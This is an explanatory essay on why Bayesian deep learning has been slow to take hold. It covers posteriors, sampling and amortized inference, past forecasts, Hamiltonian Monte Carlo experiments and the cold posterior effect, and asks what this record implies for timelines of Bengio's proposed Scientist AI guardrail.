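# Why Bayesian deep learning has lagged, and what its record implies for Scientist AI timelines

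## What Bayesian deep learning is and why Scientist AI depends on it

Bayesian deep learning applies Bayesian statistics to neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by fitting the function to data. Training usually produces one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian approach considers many possible sets, assigns each a probability given the data, and averages their predictions. Researchers have worked on this idea since the early 1990s, hoping to build networks whose stated confidence can be trusted, especially on inputs unlike the training data.

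Most neural networks in use are not Bayesian. In *Position*, a joint statement by 25 researchers in the field, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) call mainstream adoption "sluggish" and attribute this mainly to the amount of computation required. This matters for AI safety because Scientist AI, a design for a safe AI system from the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, needs the same kind of calculation at a very large scale.

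### Ordinary training finds one setting of the weights

Take a network that estimates the probability of some event from a description of the circumstances. Training starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error with a formula (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each step as

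$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w)$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla_w L$ for its slope in the direction of each weight, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The process ends at a single setting, $\hat{w}$, which statisticians call a point estimate. Every later prediction comes from $\hat{w}$ alone.

But the data rarely single out $\hat{w}$. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit about equally well. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) cites experiments that found wide valleys in the loss, where networks along the valley floor fit the training data almost equally well but make meaningfully different predictions on new inputs. The random starting weights partly determine which of these networks training reaches.

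### Bayes' rule for weights

Bayes' rule weighs the settings against one another instead of choosing among them. It needs two ingredients. The prior, $p(w)$, is how plausible each setting is before anyone has looked at the data. The likelihood, $p(D\mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the data $D$. Together they give the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

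To predict an outcome $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

This average is the posterior predictive. In Wilson's view, averaging makes a method Bayesian more than the prior or even Bayes' rule does, because ordinary training already contains much of the rule. Minimizing the standard classification loss is the same as maximizing the likelihood, and the common practice of penalizing large weights is the same as adopting a bell-shaped prior centered on zero. Ordinary training therefore moves toward a peak of the posterior and ignores the rest. This loses little if the posterior is narrow, but for neural networks the data usually leave it broad, and the ignored part can matter a lot.

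A small example shows how much. Suppose that only two networks are in the running, A and B, and that they fit the training data equally well. For some new event A gives a probability of 0.9 and B gives 0.2. Equal fit means equal likelihood, so any difference in their posterior probabilities has to come from the prior. Let it favor A, by 0.6 to 0.4. The posterior predictive is then

$$0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.2=0.62$$

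Ordinary training produces either network A or network B, depending on the random start, so the user sees a probability of 0.9 or 0.2 and no sign that the other network exists. Suppose the event is an accident and the operator halts any action with a risk above one half. An operator using B would go ahead, even though the average of the two predictions is high enough to halt the action.

### Why nobody can compute the posterior exactly

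The obstacle is the denominator in Bayes' rule, the normalizing term that makes the posterior probabilities add up to one:

$$p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

With two candidate networks, this is a sum of two terms. For a real network, it runs over every possible setting of the weights. Wilson gives the example of a network with 30 million weights, which is small by current standards. If each weight could take only two values, the sum would have $2^{30{,}000{,}000}$ terms, a number about nine million digits long.

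Simpler statistical models avoid this problem because the integral has a known formula. Arbel and colleagues list textbook pairings of prior and likelihood in which the posterior keeps the same mathematical form as the prior, so updating takes a line of algebra. A neural network's likelihood includes the entire network, and no such formula is available.

Comparing two settings is still easy because $p(D)$ cancels out of the ratio, so we can tell, for example, that one is twice as probable as the other. But averaging over settings requires knowing what share of the total probability each setting or region holds, which we can't compute. Even if we knew $p(D)$, computing the posterior predictive would require integrating over the same enormous space.

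### Noise, ignorance and the scoring of forecasts

This is worth the trouble because there are two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world or in the measurements, such as the outcome of a fair coin toss, and remains however much data is collected. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which explanation is right, and more data can resolve it.

Both kinds are present in the example. Even if A is the right network, the event fails to happen one time in ten, which is noise. The gap between A's 0.9 and B's 0.2 is ignorance, because with enough new observations the posterior would settle on one of them and the forecast would move toward 0.9 or 0.2. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability 0.62 is $0.62\times0.38$, or about 0.236. Half of that (0.118) is the average noise within the two networks, and the other half comes from the disagreement between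 them, which can't be measured with only one network.

A model should become less certain as inputs move away from its training data, because the observed data rule out fewer possible functions there. Ordinary neural networks can instead become more certain. Arbel and colleagues cite a result showing that, for a very common type of network, multiplying an input by ever larger numbers pushes the network's confidence toward certainty, even when the input has become meaningless.

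Researchers judge probabilistic forecasts in two main ways. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated model puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. According to Wilson, conventionally trained image classifiers are typically overconfident, largely because they don't account for epistemic uncertainty. Calibration alone is a weak standard. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

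The second measure, log-likelihood, also rewards a forecast for being informative. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, usually averaged over many cases. Scores closer to zero are better, and a confident mistake makes the score much worse. In the example, the scores (using natural logarithms) are as follows.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score if its true chance is 0.62 |
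|---|---|---|---|
| Network A: 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.94 |
| Network B: 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.08 |
| Average: 0.62 | −0.48 | −0.97 | −0.66 |

The averaged forecast scores worse than A when the event happens and worse than B when it does not. It scores better than either over the long run because it avoids their very bad scores.

That advantage depends on the last column's assumption that the posterior weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are sound. A poor prior can make them unsound, and so can misspecification, where none of the candidate explanations is true. Wilson, an advocate of Bayesian methods, acknowledges that the Bayesian average assumes exactly one hypothesis is correct. If the truth is a blend of several, more data can make the average worse, because the posterior keeps concentrating on a single candidate.

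### Inference from scratch and amortized inference

All practical methods for large networks approximate the posterior, and most belong to one of four families. Sampling methods take a long random walk through the space of weights, spending time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational methods pick a simple class of distributions, often bell curves, and adjust one until it is as close to the posterior as the class allows. The Laplace method trains a network normally, then fits a bell curve around the final weights using the curvature of the loss there. Ensembles train several networks from different random starts and average their predictions.

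In their standard form, all four start over when the problem changes. A new dataset requires a new walk, a new fit or a new round of training.

Amortized inference moves the work to the front. *Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2024) divides the process into a training phase and an inference phase. Suppose a scientist wants to infer some unknown quantity $\theta$, say the infection rate of a disease, from data $D$. In the training phase a computer draws a value of $\theta$ from the prior, simulates a dataset that this value could have produced, and shows the dataset to a neural network. The network outputs a probability distribution over $\theta$, written $q(\theta\mid D)$, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the value that really generated the data. The computer repeats this with a great many simulated datasets, so that training maximizes the average

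$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)}\big[\log q(\theta\mid D)\big]$$

This is the log-likelihood score again. It is best when $q(\theta\mid D)$ equals the true posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$, so a network that scores well has learned to approximate Bayesian inference without anyone calculating $p(D)$. In the inference phase, the scientist feeds in the real dataset and gets an approximate posterior from one pass through the network.

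The network doing this work is itself an ordinary point estimate, with a single setting of its weights. It outputs a probability distribution over $\theta$, whereas the four families above, applied to a neural network, produce a distribution over the network's own weights.

The term "amortized" comes from accounting, where a large initial cost is spread over many later uses. *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (2024) gives figures for a related task, working out the causal mechanisms behind a dataset. Training the amortized network took 30 hours, after which each new dataset needed at most a minute. The comparison method needed about 30 minutes per dataset. For 360 datasets, the amortized network would take at most 36 hours in total, and the comparison method about 180. The amortized network saves time only after about 62 datasets, so the comparison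 method is much faster for a single dataset. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) describes a NASA satellite that measures about a million light spectra a day, which makes repeating a slow inference for each spectrum infeasible.

The network's fast answers are less reliable. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) warns that a network trained on simulations gives a valid approximation only for the range of situations the simulator covers. Even within that range, one network used for every problem can be less accurate than a separate fit to each, a loss researchers call the amortization gap. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) therefore treats the fast answer as a first attempt and uses diagnostic checks on each dataset to determine whether to accept it or fall back on slower, more accurate sampling.

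### Scientist AI and the question it raises

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that estimates how probable statements about the world are and pursues no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it for scientific research and as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems. The paper's argument for a posterior is the same as in the two-network example, with harm as the event being predicted. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, a system that has settled on the other will allow the action, while a system that averages over both will estimate a substantial risk. In the later design described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the posterior is the only optimum of the training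 objective. That paper acknowledges that the exact posterior is intractable in general and lists approximating it efficiently as an open problem.

So the plan relies on approximating a quantity across nearly everything language can describe, when researchers have struggled to approximate it for single networks. That suggests progress will be slow, though a distinction drawn by Bengio and colleagues may weaken the inference. Most earlier work in Bayesian deep learning tried to represent a posterior over a network's weights. Scientist AI would instead use amortized inference, with one network generating explanations in proportion to their posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledged in 2025 that such methods had so far handled only narrow domains, with networks much smaller than those of the most capable AI systems. Does the slow record of Bayesian deep learning predict slow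 progress for Scientist AI, or is amortized inference different enough to need its own forecast?

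## What was predicted for probabilistic AI, and what its researchers said in 2024

Researchers have made hopeful statements about probabilistic AI since the early 1990s, but very few were predictions with a date and a result that could have proved them wrong. We need to identify those few before using this history to forecast anything about Scientist AI.

### Early claims and two competition wins

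In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) promised error bars on a network's weights and outputs, and an objective way to compare networks with each other and with other kinds of model, both of which ordinary training lacked.

The comparison relies on $p(D)$, the normalizing term in Bayes' rule, which statisticians call the evidence. For a given type of model, it is the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior. A flexible model can produce many different datasets, so it tends to give each one a lower probability. Suppose a simple model could produce any of 10 datasets with equal probability, and a flexible one any of 1,000. If both could produce the observed dataset, the evidence is 1/10 for the simple model and 1/1,000 for the flexible one, which favors the simple model by 100 to 1. MacKay found that the evidence correlated well with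 performance on new data, provided the models suited the problem. But it never became the usual way to choose a network, and most practitioners instead test the candidates on data held back from training.

In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, a 1994 doctoral thesis that later became a book, Neal argued that with a suitable prior there is no need to limit a network's size, even when data are scarce. The usual advice was to keep the network small in that case, because a large one would overfit, learning the quirks of its training examples along with the real pattern. Under a bell-shaped prior, an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that puts probabilities directly on functions.

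Neal was right that very large networks can generalize well, but developers mostly achieved this with ordinary training and huge datasets. Bayesian averaging does make error fall more steadily as networks grow. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Wilson and Izmailov tested increasingly wide versions of an image classifier. With ordinary training, the error on new images fell, rose and then fell again as the networks widened, especially when some training labels were wrong. When they averaged networks from several separate regions of the posterior, the error fell steadily.

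Both pioneers also won competitions. In the early 1990s MacKay won a contest to predict a building's energy use, with a Bayesian neural network that learned which inputs to ignore. Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won the feature selection challenge at NIPS 2003 (now NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference) with an entry that combined Bayesian neural networks and a Bayesian clustering method. The challenge had five classification problems full of decoy inputs, and three of them had far more inputs than training examples. Neal and Zhang beat strong rivals on the kind of problem where, in theory, averaging should help most. The AI boom of the following decade, however, came from problems with plentiful data.

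### A program, a review and some keynotes, 2013 to 2023

In March 2013, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning, or PPAML (DARPA, 2013). In probabilistic programming, the user writes a program that simulates how the data could have arisen, making random choices wherever something is unknown. A general-purpose inference engine then works out which random choices probably produced the real data. Users would no longer have to derive a new inference method for every model, a job that could take months.

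DARPA wanted to greatly increase the number of people who could build machine learning applications, make experts "radically more effective" and get accurate results from less data. The program was scheduled to run for 46 months, ending in 2017. Dice Insights' *DARPA Wants to Improve Machine Learning* (2013) lists narrower goals, such as shorter model code and less development time. DARPA's announcement set no numerical targets.

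The barriers did fall during those years, but mostly because of deep learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which automate the calculations for ordinary training.

The most prominent forecast came two years into the program, in Ghahramani's (2015) *Nature* review *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, which the program partly funded. Ghahramani wrote that "the coming decade promises substantial advances" based on the probabilistic framework, that probabilistic programming "could prove revolutionary" for machine intelligence and science, and that future advances in data compression would come from probabilistic machine learning. Ghahramani chose not to focus on speech recognition, image classification or the prediction of words in text, because data for these problems were abundant and uncertainty mattered less. Word prediction later produced the large language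 models that are now the most advanced AI systems.

Whether the forecast came true by 2025 depends on what counts as probabilistic. The review describes a translation network with 384 million weights as a probabilistic model. By that standard, every language model is probabilistic, since it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the forecast clearly came true. The compression forecast also holds by that standard. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a symbol to which the model assigned probability $p$, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/16 takes four. Any model that predicts text better can therefore compress it better.

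Most of the review, however, is about tracking uncertainty over parameters and models, and that part of the forecast failed for frontier AI. Halfway through the decade, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reported that there were still no publicized industrial deployments of Bayesian neural networks. Developers did find a steady use for one technique from the review, Bayesian optimization, which picks the next experiment when each one takes a lot of time or money. They adopted it to tune the training of ordinary networks.

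NeurIPS held a workshop on Bayesian deep learning from 2016. The 2017 panel included Ghahramani and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of ordinary deep learning (NeurIPS, *Panel Session*, 2017). The workshops show that interest was growing, but they were not forecasts. In the 2017 conference's Breiman lecture, an invited talk on statistics titled *On Bayesian Deep Learning and Deep Bayesian Learning*, Yee Whye Teh named two weaknesses of Bayesian learning. It was hard to scale, because no single method of computing posteriors worked well across all models, and it was rigid, because learning can go wrong when the model is wrong. Teh made no prediction and ended with open questions, including how to handle uncertainty when the model is misspecified.

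Yoshua Bengio's earlier statements were also more about research direction than dates. In a 2019 NeurIPS keynote, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning," he argued that the field had mastered fast, intuitive perception and should turn to slow, deliberate reasoning. In a 2023 post, "Scaling in the Service of Reasoning & Model-Based ML," Bengio and Edward Hu proposed an approach closer to Scientist AI, in which a system's model of the world is separate from the network that does the inference. They argued that the inference network would benefit from scale. Language models have since learned to reason step by step, but mainly through reinforcement learning on a single network, without that separation.

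The table separates whether each result arrived from whether Bayesian methods were responsible.

| Year | Claim | Deadline | Did it happen? | Through Bayesian methods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | MacKay: the evidence can identify networks that generalize | None | On small problems | Yes |
| 1994 | Neal: networks can grow without overfitting | None | Yes | Mostly not |
| 2013 | DARPA: many more people can build machine learning applications | 2017 | Yes | Mostly not |
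| 2015 | Ghahramani: substantial advances from the probabilistic framework | About 2025 | Yes, in AI generally | Only on a loose definition |
| 2015 | Ghahramani: better compression | None | Yes | Only on a loose definition |
| 2019, 2023 | Bengio: deep learning will extend to deliberate reasoning | None | Yes | Not so far |

Only two of these claims had a deadline, and neither had a threshold for how much progress would count, so the record can't fairly be called a string of failed predictions. More often, the predicted result was achieved, but Bayesian methods turned out to be unnecessary for it.

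This suggests a different risk for Scientist AI. Developers may choose a method that needs less compute even if the Bayesian one works. But if the goal is a guardrail that continues to account for dangerous explanations, a method that is only more capable does not replace the Bayesian one.

### What the field concluded in 2024

Papamarkou and colleagues wrote their position paper to promote Bayesian deep learning, which makes their admissions about its problems somewhat more credible. They attributed its slow adoption to poor scalability. Approximate inference could handle networks with millions of weights, but leading models had billions, and few researchers had tried Bayesian methods on language models. Even in scientific discovery, scientists with heavy computing demands preferred Gaussian processes. The paper concluded that the field needed applications beyond proof of concept.

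They also set a demanding requirement that uncertainty estimates take no more computing than a point estimate. Otherwise a developer might do better to spend the extra computing on making the ordinary network more accurate. An ensemble of five networks fails this requirement because it takes five times as much computing to train. The paper describes less intensive options, including methods that build an approximate posterior from the steps of a normal training run with almost no extra computing. They see "a clear path forward" but give no dates.

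In November 2024, 38 researchers spent a week on the same problem at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. Fortuin, Khan and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* that Bayesian deep learning methods often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact." They blame the difficulty of computing posteriors, the shortage of flexible priors and the lack of suitable benchmarks. Their report is only partly independent confirmation of the position paper, which 13 of the participants had also signed.

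Nine years after the *Nature* review, Ghahramani was one of the four organizers. In their statement of motivation on the Schloss Dagstuhl website, the organizers say that they have seen researchers lose faith after expecting too much, and that scaling seems to be delivering many of the original promises of Bayesian methods. That is a large retreat from 2015, and it is the strongest evidence I have found that researchers in the field consider its record disappointing.

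 The participants debated three motions.

The first was "Bayes' theorem is broken for making predictions with large models." Supporters accepted the mathematics but argued that the theorem is meant for beliefs about things in the world, and nobody has beliefs about a network's weights, which are abstract quantities. They also argued that exact inference is usually infeasible, that priors are often wrong, and that other methods take less computation. These include point estimates and conformal prediction, which turns a model's outputs into ranges that contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. Opponents replied that the theorem applies to a model of any size and that the failures come from the implementation. They conceded that its benefits may shrink as datasets grow, but saw a clear use for it in updating a pretrained model on a small dataset. The debate ended without a consensus.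 Papamarkou and colleagues counter that conformal prediction's guarantee assumes new cases are interchangeable with old ones, which Bayesian methods don't require.

The bluntest motion was "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs" (large language models). Its supporters argued that a method that can't work at that scale will become irrelevant to the field. Opponents pointed to scientific experiments and clinical trials, where data are scarce and a framework for making decisions is valuable in itself. Some participants suggested combining Bayesian methods with LLMs, using language models to supply the priors and other modern networks to do the inference. This is close to the thinking behind Scientist AI.

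The working groups agreed that other methods can sometimes provide uncertainty estimates too, and saw a stronger case for Bayesian methods in updating a model on new data without retraining it completely. Mark van der Wilk argued for choosing network designs by their Bayesian evidence, as MacKay had in 1992, but noted that it is still hard to compute. Eric Nalisnick reported no measurable benefit from treating a whole network as uncertain instead of a small part of it. Other talks were more hopeful, including Yingzhen Li's on closing the computational gap with better use of hardware and Laurence Aitchison's on whether pretraining already does what Bayesian methods are meant to do.

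Teh named scalability and wrong models as the main weaknesses in 2017, and participants in the seminar named them again in 2024. The persistence of these problems is evidence that progress on posteriors over weights will be slow. It is much weaker evidence about amortized inference, which the position paper covers in a short paragraph on future directions.

### Does a prior over weights mean anything?

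The remaining motion was "We can build subjective Bayesian priors for neural networks that we actually believe in." Supporters said priors matter most for inputs unlike the training data, experts can contribute their knowledge, and a prior over functions may be easier to specify than one over weights. Opponents answered that individual weights have no clear meaning and that no general theory explains why Bayesian methods should work in every case.

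The dispute was several years old. In a blog post that includes a section titled "A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks," Gelada and Buckman accept the Bayesian approach in general but argue that it fails for networks without a very informative prior. They compare two functions that fit the real data $D$ perfectly. The first, $f$, gives the right answer everywhere. The second, $g$, comes from training a network on $D$ plus some extra examples with wrong labels. Large networks can fit even random labels, so $g$ matches $D$ but gives wrong answers elsewhere. As with networks A and B earlier, only the prior can separate the two functions. A larger dataset may rule out this particular $g$, but the same method will produce another. If the prior gives similar probability to functions that generalize and functions that don't, the posterior can never become confident about a new input.

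Gelada and Buckman suspect that the usual bell-shaped priors give similar probability to good and bad solutions. Such priors give similar probability to nearby weights, and training moves the weights only slightly from their starting point, whether the labels are right or wrong. If Bayesian networks work anyway, perhaps it is because their approximations are far from the true posterior. Gelada and Buckman label this part speculation, and put the burden of proof on those who claim to have a good prior.

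Wilson replied that the prior over functions is what matters, and that a vague prior over weights, combined with a network designed for images, produces a prior over functions that is far from vague. Wilson also asked what the alternative was, since ordinary training makes assumptions too and ignores epistemic uncertainty altogether. Wilson and Izmailov write that a prior over weights "in isolation, has no meaning," so the two sides nearly agree on that point, but they disagree about whether the resulting prior over functions is any good.

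Wilson and Izmailov tested this on images. They gave a small untrained network random weights and measured how similarly it responded to pairs of handwritten digits. With the broadest prior they show, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.89 for images of the same digit and 0.71 to 0.81 for different digits, so the network's structure already carried some relevant information. They also trained a Gaussian process on photographs with random labels. It fitted all the training labels and scored 10.4% on new images, which is chance level for ten categories. With the true labels, the same model scored 54.3%, so a model that can fit random labels can evidently still generalize. In another test, the Bayesian evidence fell as they corrupted more labels, both for a Gaussian process and for a neural network.

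These results count against the strong version of the critique. They also suggest that the argument about nearby weights goes wrong by comparing the prior at individual points. A function's total prior probability comes from all the weight settings that produce it, and functions that generalize may have many more such settings. The neural network result is the weaker one because its evidence estimate used the Laplace method, which describes only one region of the posterior.

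This evidence shows only that the prior's probabilities lean in the right direction, and they may still be inaccurate. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) examined the weights of ordinarily trained networks and found patterns that the standard bell-shaped prior leaves out, such as correlations between neighboring weights in image networks. Building those patterns into the prior improved performance on several image datasets. So the standard prior was not the best available description of what researchers should expect, which was part of Gelada and Buckman's complaint.

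Scientist AI would avoid one of these difficulties, because its prior would cover explanations that people can read and argue about. That prior would still have to give dangerous explanations enough weight.

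## Sampling a network's full posterior, and why chips favoured training one network

Debates about priors would be easier to settle if researchers could see the posterior that a given prior leads to. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made the most determined attempt to do this for a modern network design in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation, so they set practicality aside and ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very accurate sampling method, on 512 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks).

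### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

Like other sampling methods, this one moves through the space of weights without needing $p(D)$. It works with a quantity called the energy:

$$U(w) = -\log p(D\mid w) - \log p(w)$$

Low energy means high posterior probability. Picture the energy as a landscape, with the current weights as a ball. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights rolls the ball downhill until it settles. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kicks the ball in a random direction and lets it roll without friction, so it crosses valleys and climbs slopes instead of stopping at the bottom. Each sample takes four steps:

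1. Draw a random momentum $m$ from a bell curve, with one number for each weight.
2. Simulate the roll as many short moves of size $\Delta$. Each move adjusts the momentum using the slope, shifts the weights, and adjusts the momentum again:

$$m \leftarrow m-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\Delta\, m,\qquad m\leftarrow m-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

3. Compare the total energy, $H=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2$, at the start and end of the roll. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1,\,e^{H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}})$. Otherwise return to the old weights and count them again.
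4. Save the result and kick the ball again.

A frictionless ball keeps its total energy constant, so a perfect simulation would pass step 3 every time. Short moves only approximate the roll, and step 3 corrects for the error. If the total energy has risen by 0.5, for example, the chance of acceptance is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. Larger moves cause larger errors. On an image classifier, Izmailov and colleagues measured an average acceptance probability of 72% when $\Delta$ was 0.00001, and 12.5% when the moves were fifty times as large.

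The roll also has to be long, or each sample will be almost a copy of the last. Izmailov and colleagues set its length to $\pi/2$ times the standard deviation of the prior, which came to about 0.7 for their image classifier. At 0.00001 per move, each sample takes 70,248 moves, and each move requires a full pass through the training data to compute the slope of the loss.

### Sixty million passes through the data

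Their main image classifier was ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with a few hundred thousand weights. One of its tasks was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They split 40,960 training images evenly among the chips, 80 to each, and one sample took about an hour. They ran three separate chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. All 870 samples, including the discarded ones, took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 passes to train the same network normally.

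| Method | Passes through the data | Accuracy on normal test images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 61 million | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Langevin sampling | 10,000 per chain | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| One ordinary network | 500 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

On normal images, the carefully sampled posterior was six points more accurate than a single network and one point more accurate than the ensemble. It also had the best log-likelihood, and it did best again with a different network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. So averaging over the posterior improves predictions when done properly. But Langevin sampling, which uses small random batches of data and skips the accept-or-reject step, came within 0.3 points of the carefully sampled posterior's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation.

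The single network's score is also unusually low. Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, because it has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Florian Wenzel and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-20 with augmentation and reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 in 200 passes. The two versions of the network differ slightly, but a developer who wanted accuracy would have had no reason to sample.

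The results were less favourable to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on corrupted images, which are the same test photographs with blur, noise and other damage. It did about as badly as a single network and six points worse than the ensemble, even though researchers often recommend Bayesian methods for this kind of shift. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) cites a follow-up study that traced such failures to the standard prior.

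This could happen if, for example, one corner of the picture is black in every training image. The data then contain no evidence about the weights attached to that corner, so their posterior is as spread out as their prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks them to zero. Noise in that corner of a new image therefore changes the sampled networks' predictions at random but doesn't affect the ordinary network's. The follow-up study reduced the problem with a prior adapted to the inputs.

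A guardrail built on Scientist AI would have the same problem. If the data contain no information about some feature of a new situation, the guardrail's estimate would depend on the prior, however accurate the inference.

Even 61 million passes did not guarantee that the chains sampled the exact posterior. By a standard test, the chains agreed well on 91% of the predicted probabilities, but some individual weights clearly had different distributions in different chains.

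### When the exact target predicts worse

A year earlier, Wenzel and colleagues had raised a more basic doubt, which was whether an accurate posterior is worth having at all. They sampled from altered versions of it:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

At a temperature $T$ of 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures sharpen it by moving probability toward the settings that were already most probable, and as $T$ approaches zero only the peak remains. A temperature of 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times, with a correspondingly narrower prior. In the earlier example, this temperature changes the posterior probabilities of networks A and B from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.98 and 0.02. The averaged forecast rises from 0.62 to 0.89, almost the same as A's forecast alone.

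Lowering the temperature $T$ below 1 makes the posterior overconfident by Bayesian logic, yet it improved the predictions, a result known as the cold posterior effect. On CIFAR-10, the posterior at $T=1$ did worse than a single ordinary network, while temperatures below 0.1 did better than both. For film reviews, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues found that several earlier papers had used cold posteriors, in two cases by accident, and they knew of no published work with good results at $T=1$.

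They then looked for the cause. Their sampler passed new accuracy checks and matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small networks, and changing the batch size didn't remove the effect. They suspected the prior, because a network drawn at random from it tended to put nearly all images into the same few categories. They questioned whether more accurate approximations are useful if the true posterior is poor.

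Izmailov and colleagues found a less alarming answer when they reran the earlier code without data augmentation and the effect disappeared. Kapoor and colleagues later explained why augmentation matters, starting from the likelihood used in nearly all classification.

That likelihood has no setting for how reliable the labels are. If a model starts out treating every possible set of category probabilities for an image as equally plausible, then after it sees one label, the expected probability of that label is only $2/(C+1)$, where $C$ is the number of categories. With 100 categories, that is about 2%. A real network's prior isn't flat like this, so the actual figure will differ. But the labels in CIFAR are almost all correct, and a sensible model should be nearly certain of them.

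Augmentation makes the model even less certain, because the sampler spreads the evidence from one image across many altered copies. Cooling the posterior restores the lost confidence. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the usual likelihood with one that sets the amount of label noise directly. Without cooling ($T=1$), the new likelihood matched or beat the cold posteriors, even with augmentation.

Other researchers doubt that there is a single cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect using each of the three factors in its title on its own. Curation means that benchmark builders discard images whose labels people disagree about, so the remaining labels are cleaner than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the conditions for the effect have been hard to identify precisely. A doctoral thesis,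 *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), argues that the effect appears only when the posterior underfits, meaning it fits the training data less closely than it should. These findings are compatible. Augmentation seems to explain most of the original result, but anything that leaves a model too unsure of its training data could produce the same effect.

The cold posterior effect shows that exact inference preserves a mistake in the likelihood, so it is not evidence against Bayes' rule. Experts took years to find such a mistake in the likelihood used for some of the most heavily studied datasets in the field. Scientist AI would need a likelihood for statements in ordinary language, where the right amount of noise is probably much harder to judge.

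### The arithmetic for 10 billion weights

A network with 10 billion weights, which is modest for a language model, shows how the costs add up.

The simplest complete description of uncertainty around one solution is a bell curve with a full covariance matrix, a table of how each weight varies with every other. For a network with $10^{10}$ weights, the matrix has $10^{20}$ entries. Standard calculations with such a matrix take a number of operations that grows with the cube of its width, here about $10^{30}$. By a common rule of thumb, training the network on a trillion pieces of text takes about $6\times10^{22}$ operations, so the matrix calculation would take as many operations as about 17 million training runs.

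Treating the weights as independent shrinks the table to one mean and one variance per weight, which only doubles the storage but makes the approximation less accurate. Suppose the data show that two weights must add up to 1 but don't determine either one. The posterior is then a long, narrow diagonal ridge, which independent bell curves can't follow. They either cover a short piece of it, which understates the uncertainty, or spread out over many settings that fit the data badly.

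| Approach | Numbers stored | Storage at 2 bytes each | Training runs | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | $10^{10}$ | 20 gigabytes | 1 | 1 |
| Independent bell curves, 10 draws | $2\times10^{10}$ | 40 gigabytes | About 1 | 10 |
| Ensemble of 10 | $10^{11}$ | 200 gigabytes | 10 | 10 |
| Full covariance matrix | $10^{20}$ | 200 million terabytes | Out of reach | Out of reach |

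Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs no such matrix, but it also takes too much compute. Developers of language models typically pass through most of their text about once. At 70,248 passes per sample, one sample would take as much compute as 70,000 training runs, and a larger network would probably need even shorter moves.

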